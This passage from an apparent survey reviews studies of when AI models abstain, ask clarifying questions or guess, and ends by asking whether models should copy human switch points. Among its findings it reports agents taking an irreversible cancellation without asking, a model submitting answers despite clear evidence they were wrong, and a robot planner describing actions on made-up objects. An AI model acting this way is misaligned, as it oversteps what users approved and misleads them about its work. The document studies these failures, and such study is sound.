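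A lower tolerance for errors will not prevent this failure if the agent applies it only at the end. Asking the user would have taken one message before the cancellation, but afterwards it could no longer save the original booking. The agent needs to weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of asking before each irreversible step. It also needs to finish any checks that change nothing, such as looking for available seats, before it cancels.

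Better information would not have prevented most of the failures either. Some problems, such as two conflicting records, became visible only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on tasks with such problems, the agent continued after a tool had shown it the problem.

### Does longer reasoning make models abstain less?

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested whether reasoning leads models to answer questions they would otherwise decline. Seven models answered 31 questions for which Bogdan thought the right response was "cannot be determined". Twenty of these asked for forecasts of events with few or no precedents, and others concerned invented objects or customs. As a control, the models also answered 14 arithmetic and probability questions with definite answers. Each model answered every question five times under each of five instructions, which gave 7,875 responses.

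| Instruction | Chose "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| At most 3 steps | 66.5% |
| About 7 steps | 64.7% |
| About 15 steps | 64.4% |
| As many steps as needed | 62.1% |

After allowing for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimated that abstention fell by 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). Most of the fall came with the first few steps of reasoning, and longer reasoning added little. Accuracy on the control questions fell by less than 2 points, so longer responses were not simply worse overall.

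The effect of reasoning on abstention varied greatly between models. Abstention clearly fell in three Qwen2.5 models, by nearly 40 points in one of them. It fell less in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither result was conclusive by itself. Mistral-7B showed no clear effect, and phi3.5, the smallest model, did better when told to reason. In a further check that let the effect differ between questions, the probability that reasoning reduced abstention was 93.5%, just short of the 95% that Bogdan had required for the main result.

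Bogdan counts the fall as a loss of accuracy, which is debatable. Nobody can know today whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total by 2030, but a forecaster might reasonably answer "no" if that seemed much more likely. One question in the pilot asked whether to commit a company to a joint standard without knowing what other companies would do. Mistral-7B always replied "cannot be determined" when answering directly and never after reasoning. A manager who has to decide may prefer an answer. The control questions did not measure unnecessary abstention, so they cannot show whether reasoning made the models worse at recognising unanswerable questions or just more willing to answer.

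On the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, step-by-step reasoning also had mixed effects, reducing abstention in some models and increasing it in others. Bogdan's study included no models trained specifically for long reasoning, so it doesn't show how they would behave. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested one such model, GPT-5-mini, and found that more reasoning improved its choices between acting and escalating even when the prompt stated no costs. For Qwen3.5-9B, more reasoning helped only when the prompt also said how much an error would cost.

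## Asking a clarifying question instead of guessing

An agent that asks a clarifying question is trying to get the missing information so that it can finish the task, whereas an agent that abstains leaves the task undone. Asking takes somebody's time and attention, which the agent wastes if no answer could change what it does next.

### How people ask in conversation

Linguists call the way speakers deal with misunderstandings "repair". *Conversational repairs on Reddit* divides a repair into three steps: a trouble source, such as an unclear phrase; an initiation, in which somebody signals the problem; and a completion. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared conversations in 12 languages from 8 language families. In all of them, listeners frequently signaled that a message was unclear so that the speaker could fix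 it.

*On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* lists five common ways to start a repair in English. The examples below are invented replies to "take the white ones after dinner".

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Interjection or general question word | "Huh?" |
| Specific question word | "When?" |
| Partial repeat with a question word | "The white what?" |
| Partial repeat | "The white ones?" |
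| Proposed understanding | "You mean the ibuprofen?" |

Clarifying questions differ in how precisely they identify the problem. "Huh?" takes the listener almost no effort, but the speaker has to work out what went wrong and probably say everything again. Suggesting an interpretation takes the listener more thought, but the speaker can confirm it with a "yes". This also matters for AI models, because "could you clarify?" and "do you mean the 1982 film?" each count as one question but take different amounts of the user's time.

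Repair takes little time in face-to-face conversation because the answer comes at once. On Reddit, users often start repairs that nobody completes. An AI agent working alone for an hour may be closer to Reddit than to face-to-face conversation, because its user may be away by the time it asks a question.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

But people don't ask about everything that is unclear. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 typed dialogues between pairs of people building structures from coloured blocks in a virtual world. In each pair, the architect could see the target structure but could not touch the blocks, and the builder placed them on the architect's instructions.

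The dialogues contained 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions, and about three quarters of the dialogues had at least one of each kind. They also contained 40 ambiguous references, such as "that" or "the red end", which could mean two or more things. The researchers found only one case in which such a reference was even close to the subject of a later question.

Many of these ambiguities were harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly which blocks "that" covers. Builders mostly asked about missing details of the task, such as "what color blocks?" or "how should they be oriented". Sometimes they asked whether a pattern was about to repeat, which could save the architect several instructions.

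Builders also had an alternative to asking first, which was to place the blocks and then type "like that?". Whether this is better depends on how much work a mistake would waste. Suppose that a question costs a, a quick check afterwards costs k, redoing the work costs r, and the builder's first guess is right with probability p. Asking first is cheaper when

a < k + (1 − p) × r.

Suppose a question takes 10 seconds, a check takes 2 seconds, and the builder is 60% sure. If a mistake would take 5 seconds to fix (moving one block), acting and checking takes 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4 seconds on average, so the builder should act. If it would take two minutes to fix (rebuilding a whole wall), acting and checking takes 50 seconds on average, so the builder should ask.

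Madge and colleagues describe two cases in which builders might have done better to ask a clarifying question. One architect told the builder to place blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed wrong, had to correct the work and then asked "like that?". Another architect said "now the same thing on the other side", and the builder mirrored the structure the wrong way and had to make extensive changes.

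The researchers replayed the dialogues to several language models, which took the builder's place at selected moments. In both cases, a model asked about the ambiguous phrase straight away. The human builders asked about none of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the virtual world. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about 5 of them, and DeepSeek-R1 8B about 3. The older Llama 2 13B asked about none, or up to 3 when prompted to reason step by step.

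This comparison probably overstates how readily the models ask questions. Their prompt required them to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, but the human builders had no such requirement. The study did not measure whether the models' questions would have saved any work. None of the models shared the human habit of acting and then asking "like that?", although their reply format allowed both an action and a question.

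### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Without such an instruction, models rarely ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which human annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models answered each question and, in a separate test, judged whether it was ambiguous. The researchers repeated both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages added to the prompt. These are the results for six of the models:

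| Model | Judged ambiguous questions to be ambiguous | Judged clear questions to be ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions | The same, with passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
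| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

(One of the paper's tables labels the two Claude models as version 4.5, so their exact versions are uncertain.)

GPT-4.1 recognised three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on almost none of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect more ambiguity than their responses show, and suggest that training rewards direct answers.

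The second column of figures weakens this conclusion. GPT-4.1 also judged more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so its sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.6. Qwen2.5-14B's sensitivity was almost zero. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about 654 of the 1,000 questions, and a third of those requests would have been about clear questions. Most users would not tolerate that. These models would therefore also need to recognise ambiguity better before it made sense for them to act on it.

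The low rates of asking also have a reasonable explanation. The models were prompted to answer, and a response that named all three actresses would have counted as a direct answer, with no separate tally of such responses. For a short factual question, covering every reading is often better than asking, because the user gets the information without another exchange.

Adding passages made the models more accurate and less likely to ask. GPT-4.1's accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 53% to 59%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 44% to 57%, while its rate of asking fell by half. Yet an article about the three films does not show which one the user meant. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. GPT-4o's judgments fit this explanation. With passages, it called 62% of ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80%, and 36% of clear ones, down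 from 62%. It became only slightly better at telling the two apart, so the main change was that it became less inclined to call any question ambiguous.

### Vague instructions and similar-looking pieces

An instruction in a collaborative puzzle can be unclear because of its wording or because of which pieces are on the table. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a human Helper sees the target pattern and an AI Worker sees 24 easily confused pieces. The Helper describes each piece, such as "the pink spiral piece", and the Worker must find and place it. The researchers replayed the Helpers' instructions to three models and counted how often each model asked for clarification.

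| Model | Asked when shown images of the pieces | Asked when given text descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

When models did ask, they nearly always asked a specific question about the pieces that might be confused. To find out whether the questions came at useful moments, the researchers compared them with what the Worker in the original recording had done. With images, GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the turns where the Worker had placed the wrong piece and 11.1% of the turns where the Worker had placed the right one. With text descriptions, the rates were 29.4% and 26.5%, a difference too small to be reliable. The other two models asked too rarely to tell whether their questions were well timed. GPT-5's result with images is only suggestive, because GPT-5 might have found the right piece on some of the turns that the Worker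 got wrong.

The researchers also rewrote the instructions at four levels, from overly detailed to vague. Few other tests degrade an instruction step by step. With each step towards vagueness, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became about 24 percentage points less likely to place a piece, and so more likely to defer, compared with 9 points for GPT-4.1.

The models did not do so when the difficulty came from the pieces on the board. When the researchers made more of the available pieces resemble the target, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but the models kept placing pieces about as often. When asked for the probability that each piece was the right one, a model that faced several similar pieces usually did not spread the probability among them. It often gave the highest probability to a single wrong piece that resembled the target, with almost the same confidence. Such a model has no reason to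 ask, because it has not detected that two pieces fit the description. Training it to compare the pieces would help more than training it to ask more often.

An agent that can't detect its own mistakes can still help its partner catch them. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded turns to 210 people and asked whether they would accept the Worker's placement. Only one group of participants could see the Worker's board.

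| What participants received | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The Worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| An added description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus doubt on about half of the wrong turns | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus doubt when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

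The Workers' original messages often repeated the Helper's words, so participants could not tell correct placements from wrong ones. A precise description of the chosen piece let them catch many more errors without rejecting more correct placements. Adding expressions of doubt helped further when the experimenters, who knew the answers, chose where to add them. When the model's own uncertainty determined where doubt was expressed, participants rejected many more correct placements and caught only slightly more wrong ones than with the description alone.

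The block builders could check their work by typing "like that?" because the architect could see it. A Worker whose board is hidden from the Helper would have to say which piece it had placed, using different words from the Helper's.

### A price for each question

None of the tests so far penalizes asking a question, so none can show whether a model asks too much or too little. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a block-building game with such a penalty, called Build What I Mean. The builder earns 10 points for a correct structure and loses 10 for a wrong one. It may ask one question per structure, which loses it 5 points. The 20-point difference between a correct structure and a wrong one is four times the penalty for asking. If the answer guarantees a correct structure, R is 4 and the builder should ask when it is less than 75% sure of being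 right.

The game has two speakers, Pia and Lisa, who each give 20 instructions. Twelve of each speaker's instructions leave out the colour or the number of blocks, such as "build a yellow stack" after "stack three green blocks". The natural guess is that the second stack also has three blocks. This kind of guess is always right for Pia but right only 4 times out of 12 for Lisa. A builder who has learned this should never question Pia and should question Lisa about every incomplete instruction.

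The table compares three fixed strategies with three models. The points are calculated from the rules and each model's accuracy and number of questions. The strategies' points are for a builder who makes no other mistakes and knows from the start what each speaker is like.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Right | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
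| Ask about every incomplete instruction | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right much more often than GPT-5.1, but it lost so many points by asking questions that it scored lower. No model distinguished much between the speakers. In a pilot with no penalty for questions, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so GPT-5.1's lack of questions was probably an overreaction to the penalty.

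Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction and still got 14.4% of structures wrong, so an answer to a clarifying question did not guarantee a correct structure. As with a fallible helper, this puts the threshold for asking somewhat below 0.75.

Bila and colleagues also ran a version without questions, in which the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1's ratings distinguished the speakers best, yet it never asked Lisa anything when questions were allowed. This is more convincing evidence than the study of factual questions that a model can recognise a problem without asking about it, because only the unreliable speaker lowered GPT-5.1's confidence.

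Half of the people who had played an earlier version asked no questions. The other 40 adjusted their questions to the speaker, asking about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. They lost no points for asking and received no answers, so these figures don't show how they would behave under the point penalties the models faced.

### Gaps found during the work

An agent that writes software often can't tell at the start what it will need to know. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem with 150 programming tasks and 150 tasks that require a database query. Each task has three to five gaps, for a total of 1,131. A necessary fact is missing in 42% of the gaps, a request has several readings in 36%, and two requirements contradict each other in 22%. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying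 how short a stop must be to count as quick.

Agents discover most of the gaps only after they start. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and run queries, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The agent here has to ask for the missing information, use the answer and finish the job, whereas in Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain test it could pass a task with missing information by stopping.

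The agent asks its questions through a tool run by another language model, which has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a gap, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Two proportions then describe how well an agent asks:

- precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked
- recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task

The main score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

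Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has four gaps and an agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 3/5 = 60%, its recall is 3/4 = 75%, and its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 67%. If the agent asks only one question and it resolves a gap, its precision is 100%, its recall is 25%, and its Ask-F1 is 40%. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

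The harmonic mean of precision and recall discourages an agent from asking about everything, but it doesn't correspond to any particular ratio between the harm of asking an unnecessary question and the harm of failing to ask a necessary one. It weights precision and recall equally, whether an unnecessary question wastes five seconds or interrupts a surgeon.

In the table below, the columns for completed tasks count those that the model solved in at least one of three attempts.

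| Model | Completed with all the information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
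| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The large drop in completed tasks partly reflects the design, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it has a 13% chance of resolving all four in one attempt and a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to what Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks, so a moderate weakness in asking is enough to explain their results.

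The models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task, about half of them relevant, and missed most of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per programming task, more than the average of 3.6 gaps, but still resolved only about a third of them. More questions would help GPT-5.4, while Claude needed better ones. (Its precision may be slightly unfair to it, since a human colleague might have given a useful reply to a question that the tool called irrelevant.)

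Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but didn't act on it. The researchers examined database tasks on which models had pursued the wrong goal or made up information, even though they could have asked a question. In 8 of Claude's 20 such failures, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

Results for two newer models suggest progress, at least at OpenAI. Averaged over both kinds of task, recall rose from 25% for GPT-5.4 to 53% for GPT-5.5, while precision stayed at 53%. Asking more questions would normally lower precision, so GPT-5.5 seems to be better at finding the gaps. It completed 32% of the programming tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more programming tasks than Opus 4.6 (15% against 9%), but its recall hardly changed and its overall precision fell from 40% to 36%.

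### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train the open model Qwen3 32B. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it earned up to 1 more point in proportion to the share of gaps it had found, but nothing for completing the task.

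Under these rewards, a question that finds a new gap in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. Asking therefore raises the model's score on average if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. A developer whose users dislike interruptions would want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of completed tasks all improved. Each copy also got better at asking questions in the other kind of task, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of noticing uncertainty that it could not resolve alone. The rise in precision supports this, because a model that had only learned to ask more questions should have asked a larger share of irrelevant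 ones. But every task had at least three gaps, so the trained model might still ask unnecessary questions when an instruction is complete.

### Questions from Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed real-world use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

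A sample of 500,000 completed turns gives the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in eight stops was to clarify an unclear request. Offering the user a choice between approaches is similar to proposing an understanding in conversation, because the user only has to pick one.

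User interruptions give a rough idea of how often Claude Code should have asked a question and didn't. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, or between 1.6% and 2.9% of all turns. A question might have prevented some of these interruptions. The figure leaves out the most worrying wrong assumptions, which are those that users noticed only later or not at all.

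Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Claude itself also classified the sessions and the reasons for stopping.

### Do models ask too little?

A test of robot planners seems to give the clearest evidence that they do. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed models photographs of indoor scenes with 6,069 instructions that, by their criteria, a robot should not carry out as given. Some instructions named an object that was not there, and others could refer to several objects, such as "move the wooden block to the edge of the table" when the table held several wooden blocks. The researchers counted a request for clarification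 as abstaining.

| Model | Abstained when several objects fitted | Abstained when the object was missing | Abstained overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0% | 75.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.8% | 47.7% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 59.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 1.9% | 31.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.4% | 23.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 10.4% | 12.9% |
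| Average | 2.6% | 41.3% | 20.5% |

The prompt explains part of this. The researchers had asked the models to describe what they would do to complete the task and to be "concise and action-oriented". When the researchers added a policy listing good reasons to abstain, overall abstention rose from 18% to 91% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The test included no instructions that a robot should simply carry out, so it doesn't measure how often the more cautious models would question such instructions.

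The human builders are a useful comparison for the 2.6%. GPT-5.4 asked about none of the 420 instructions that fitted several objects, and the builders asked about none of their 16 ambiguous references to objects. For instructions like these, a low rate of asking isn't a fault in itself. If a robot picks up the wrong wooden block, its owner can correct it in a few seconds, whereas being asked every time would be tiresome.

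The more important difference is that the builders then showed the architect the result, invited corrections and fixed their mistakes. The robot test ends after one reply, so it can't show whether a robot would do the same. In 430 other replies, GPT-5.4 made up an object that was not in the photograph and described what it would do with it, which suggests that it might not give its owner a fair chance to object.

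Guessing is much harder to defend in the programming and database tasks. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed connection three times. They also kept only tasks that models completed at most 5% of the time without asking. A wrong guess can look like finished work, and the user may not discover the mistake for weeks. Models ask too little on tasks like these, but because the tasks were selected this way, the results don't measure how often such gaps occur in everyday work.

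The right number of questions therefore depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong, how much work a wrong guess would waste and whether anyone would notice the mistake. Build What I Mean varies only how likely a guess is to be wrong. In that test, Gemini asked Pia far too many questions and GPT-5.1 asked Lisa far too few. A better test would also vary how long a mistake takes to undo and whether the user can see the result, and would let the model choose whether to ask first, act and then check, or act without doing either.

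## Should models switch where people switch?

The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* scores models by how far their abstention rates are from a target that human annotators set. A developer could do the same for blurred labels or vague instructions by finding the severity at which people start to defer and training a model to start there too. The model's confidence at that point could still differ from people's.

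Someone who favours matching needs some or all of these premises:

1. People's switch points reflect sound judgement.
2. A switch point that suits a person also suits a model facing the same degradation.
3. People can predict and oversee a model more easily if it behaves in a familiar way.
4. Developers have no better standard.

If people judge well when to defer, and their switch points also suit models, then matching those points gives the right answers. Even if matching made models somewhat less accurate, it could be justified because it makes them easier to oversee. It could also be justified for now because there is no alternative.

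### How good people's judgement is

People have had to decide when to stop guessing for much longer than machines have, and many have suffered from deciding badly. Their habits may therefore reflect consequences that nobody has written down. A pharmacist who won't fill a smudged prescription has probably never estimated R, but may have learned from complaints and colleagues' mistakes how legible a prescription has to be. Laboratory results give this idea some support. Volunteers who classified tones mostly skipped the ones they could hardly tell apart, and fingerprint examiners demand more evidence when an error seems worse to them.

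The same research gives reasons not to copy people. Pilots in simulators flew on into bad weather, students left blanks that lowered their scores, and examiners who saw the same prints committed to a conclusion at very different points. People also need to see the consequences of their decisions to learn from them, so the premise is most credible for work with quick and clear feedback.

When people disagree about when to defer, it is also unclear what a model should match. Suppose everyone in a group reads blurred labels as well as the person in the earlier example, and R is 4. Half switch at level 2.4 and half at level 4.4, so half of the group defers at levels 3 and 4. A model trained to reproduce these rates might defer at random on half of the labels at each level, which nobody in the group does. If the model reads as well as they do, it would lose an average of 2.1 units in total on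 one label from each level. It would lose an average of only 1.6 if it acted at level 3 and deferred at level 4.

The average switch point is 3.4, which leads to that better policy. But averaging works here only because half the group is too cautious and the other half is too bold by the same amount. It can't correct an error most people share, such as turning back too late.

Defenders of matching can reply that a model should copy only good judges, such as pilots whose decisions turn out well. This is a better target, but to identify good judges, a developer has to know how their decisions turned out and how serious the mistakes were, and could use the same information to set the model's threshold directly. Good judges are more useful where outcomes are unknown. If experienced pharmacists switch sensibly on labels with verified doses, a developer can estimate their R from those choices and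 use it for other labels.

### When the model sees worse or better than a person

Severe degradation removes the information for people and models alike. Neither a radiologist nor a medical model can learn anything from a black rectangle, and nobody could have worked out some of the blurred labels in the chart experiment. When people judge a question unanswerable in these cases, their judgement also applies to the model, unless the model has another source of information.

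At intermediate severities, people and models can get different amounts of information from the same image. In the earlier example, a model that copied the person's switch point, level 3.4, would act at that level with only a 52% chance of being right. With R = 4, the average penalty for acting there is 0.48 × 4 = 1.92, while the penalty for deferring is 1.

A model that reads better than people would have the opposite problem. Suppose a second model has chances of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 at the five levels. With R = 4, it should switch at level 4.4. If it copies the person, it will call the pharmacist about labels it could have read. The table compares all three at level 3.4.

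| | Weaker model | Person | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Average cost of acting | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Cost of deferring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R for which this switch point would be right | 2.1 | 4 | 11 |

A model that switches where the person does loses units on labels whose blur falls between its own best switch point and the person's. If labels are spread evenly over the levels of blur, the weaker model loses an average of 0.48 units on each of these labels, and the stronger model loses 0.39. Matching the person's switch point therefore makes weak models answer too often and strong ones defer too often. With medicines, answering too often is the more serious fault, because a patient may take the wrong dose, whereas an unnecessary call only takes up somebody's time.

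No single correction to a model's switch point will work for every kind of damage. A model may handle noise better than people do but glare worse, so the best point for it to switch from answering to deferring could be later than theirs for noise and earlier for glare.

Deferring may also be more trouble for a model than for a person. Someone who can't read a label can tilt it towards the light, while an app has to ask its user for another photograph. If tilting the box is a tenth as much trouble as taking a new photograph, and either one would make the dose clear, the same wrong dose gives an R of 40 for the person and 4 for the app. The person should look again when they are less than 97.5% sure, but the app should ask only when it is less than 75% sure. If the app used the person's threshold, it would ask for unnecessary photographs whenever it was between 75% and 97.5% sure.

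The premise is more plausible for ambiguous instructions. If someone says "move the wooden block" and there are several on the table, only the speaker knows which one they meant, and sharper eyesight doesn't help. A person and a model that know the speaker equally well should be about equally unsure. In practice they often know different things. For example, a model may have notes from last month's conversations, while a colleague in the room can see where the speaker is looking.

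### Familiar behaviour and oversight

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* gives a reason to want human-like behaviour for its own sake. People cooperate partly by imagining what a partner is thinking and will do next. If an AI system reasons and behaves in human-like ways, its users can more easily understand it, predict its actions and coordinate with it, and they spend less effort making sense of surprises. For example, a nurse who checks an app's readings of labels could guess which ones it would decline to read by asking herself whether she could read them.

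But she might then trust the app's answers the way she trusts a colleague's. At level 3.4, a colleague who names a dose is right 75% of the time, while the weaker model is right only 52% of the time when it names one. If a model that reads badly switches where people switch, it no longer declines more often than they do, so she loses a warning sign.

The same paper distinguishes human-like behaviour from human-level performance, and notes that a system can reach human-like judgements through quite different internal processes. A model that switches where people do on ordinary labels may therefore still behave strangely on unusual ones. MedGemma, for instance, diagnosed the same skin condition from every black image in its skin-lesion test. A nurse who had only seen a model handle ordinary cases would not expect that.

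People can also predict machines that don't resemble them, such as lifts and smoke alarms. But the machine has to do the same thing in the same circumstances, which current models often fail to do. MedGemma's abstentions on blurred retinal images changed greatly when the researchers moved "I don't know" to another place in the list of options. Fixing such inconsistency would probably help oversight more than moving the average switch point closer to a person's.

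Resemblance to people does help those who use a system only occasionally, because they can draw on their experience of other people from the start instead of having to learn an unfamiliar rule. For a nurse who uses the same app every day, that advantage soon becomes small.

### How people react to an AI that abstains

Oversight also depends on whether people keep considering a model's advice once the model starts to abstain. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 online participants, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each time, they chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice.

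In one group, the AI advised on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give recommendations when it judged its input beneficial. This group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups received good advice, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to the recommended option.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
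|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants who accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental effort reported by self-rated experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental effort reported by others (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Abstention made self-rated experts more receptive to later advice. The others became less receptive, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance. There were 115 self-rated experts and 340 others, so the two differences roughly cancel out, and an average over the whole sample would show almost no effect.

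The abstentions seem to have stopped the experts from losing interest. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% during the experiment when the AI always advised. When it sometimes abstained, acceptance rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion is tiring, and that occasional abstentions give some relief. But they estimate that lower reported effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of increased acceptance, so something else probably contributed to the 15-point difference.

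The AI abstained at random, and participants never found out whether its advice was right. This design isolates the reaction to abstention, but it can't show how people would react to a model that abstains on the right questions. The comparison group also received two recommendations to choose a different but equally good option, which may have irritated some people. The researchers found no sign that this disagreement had put experts off.

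"Expert" here means someone who thinks highly of their own financial skill. The accuracy of participants' first answers did not predict how they reacted to abstention. A model designed to abstain more often for confident users would therefore also abstain more often for overconfident beginners, who may need its advice most. Still, the results give reason to doubt that one switch point suits every user, even for the same model and task.

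### Whether developers have anything better

Someone who accepts all these objections might still favour matching for lack of an alternative. A cost-based threshold requires a value for R, which people disagree about, and a reliable estimate of the chance of being right, which many models lack when information is poor. Researchers don't need either one to observe when people defer. Ulery and colleagues relied on the collective judgement of fingerprint examiners for a similar reason.

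Copying people's switch points still implicitly sets an R, though. In the example, it makes the weaker model behave as if R were 2.1, a value nobody chose.

Basing the threshold on a rough guess at R would usually work better than copying the person. Suppose that the true R is 4, the weaker model is calibrated, and labels are spread evenly over the levels of blur. The threshold then loses less than copying the person as long as the developer's guess at R is between about 2.1 and 15. The model doesn't have to be perfectly calibrated either. If the developer gets R right, the model would have to be overconfident by 23 percentage points before copying the person worked as well.

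Some models are more overconfident than that. In the fog test, Qwen3-VL-2B was overconfident by 44 points at a visibility of 7.8 metres. If it deferred only when its internal confidence fell below 0.75, it would still answer many questions about images it could not see well enough. Making it defer wherever people do could prevent many errors. A rule based on the model's measured accuracy at each visibility would be better, but it requires test images with known answers. Without them, people's switch points are a reasonable temporary limit.

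### Other targets

Developers can choose among several targets, and each sacrifices something.

| Target | What the developer needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A person's switch point | records of when people defer | fit to the model's ability |
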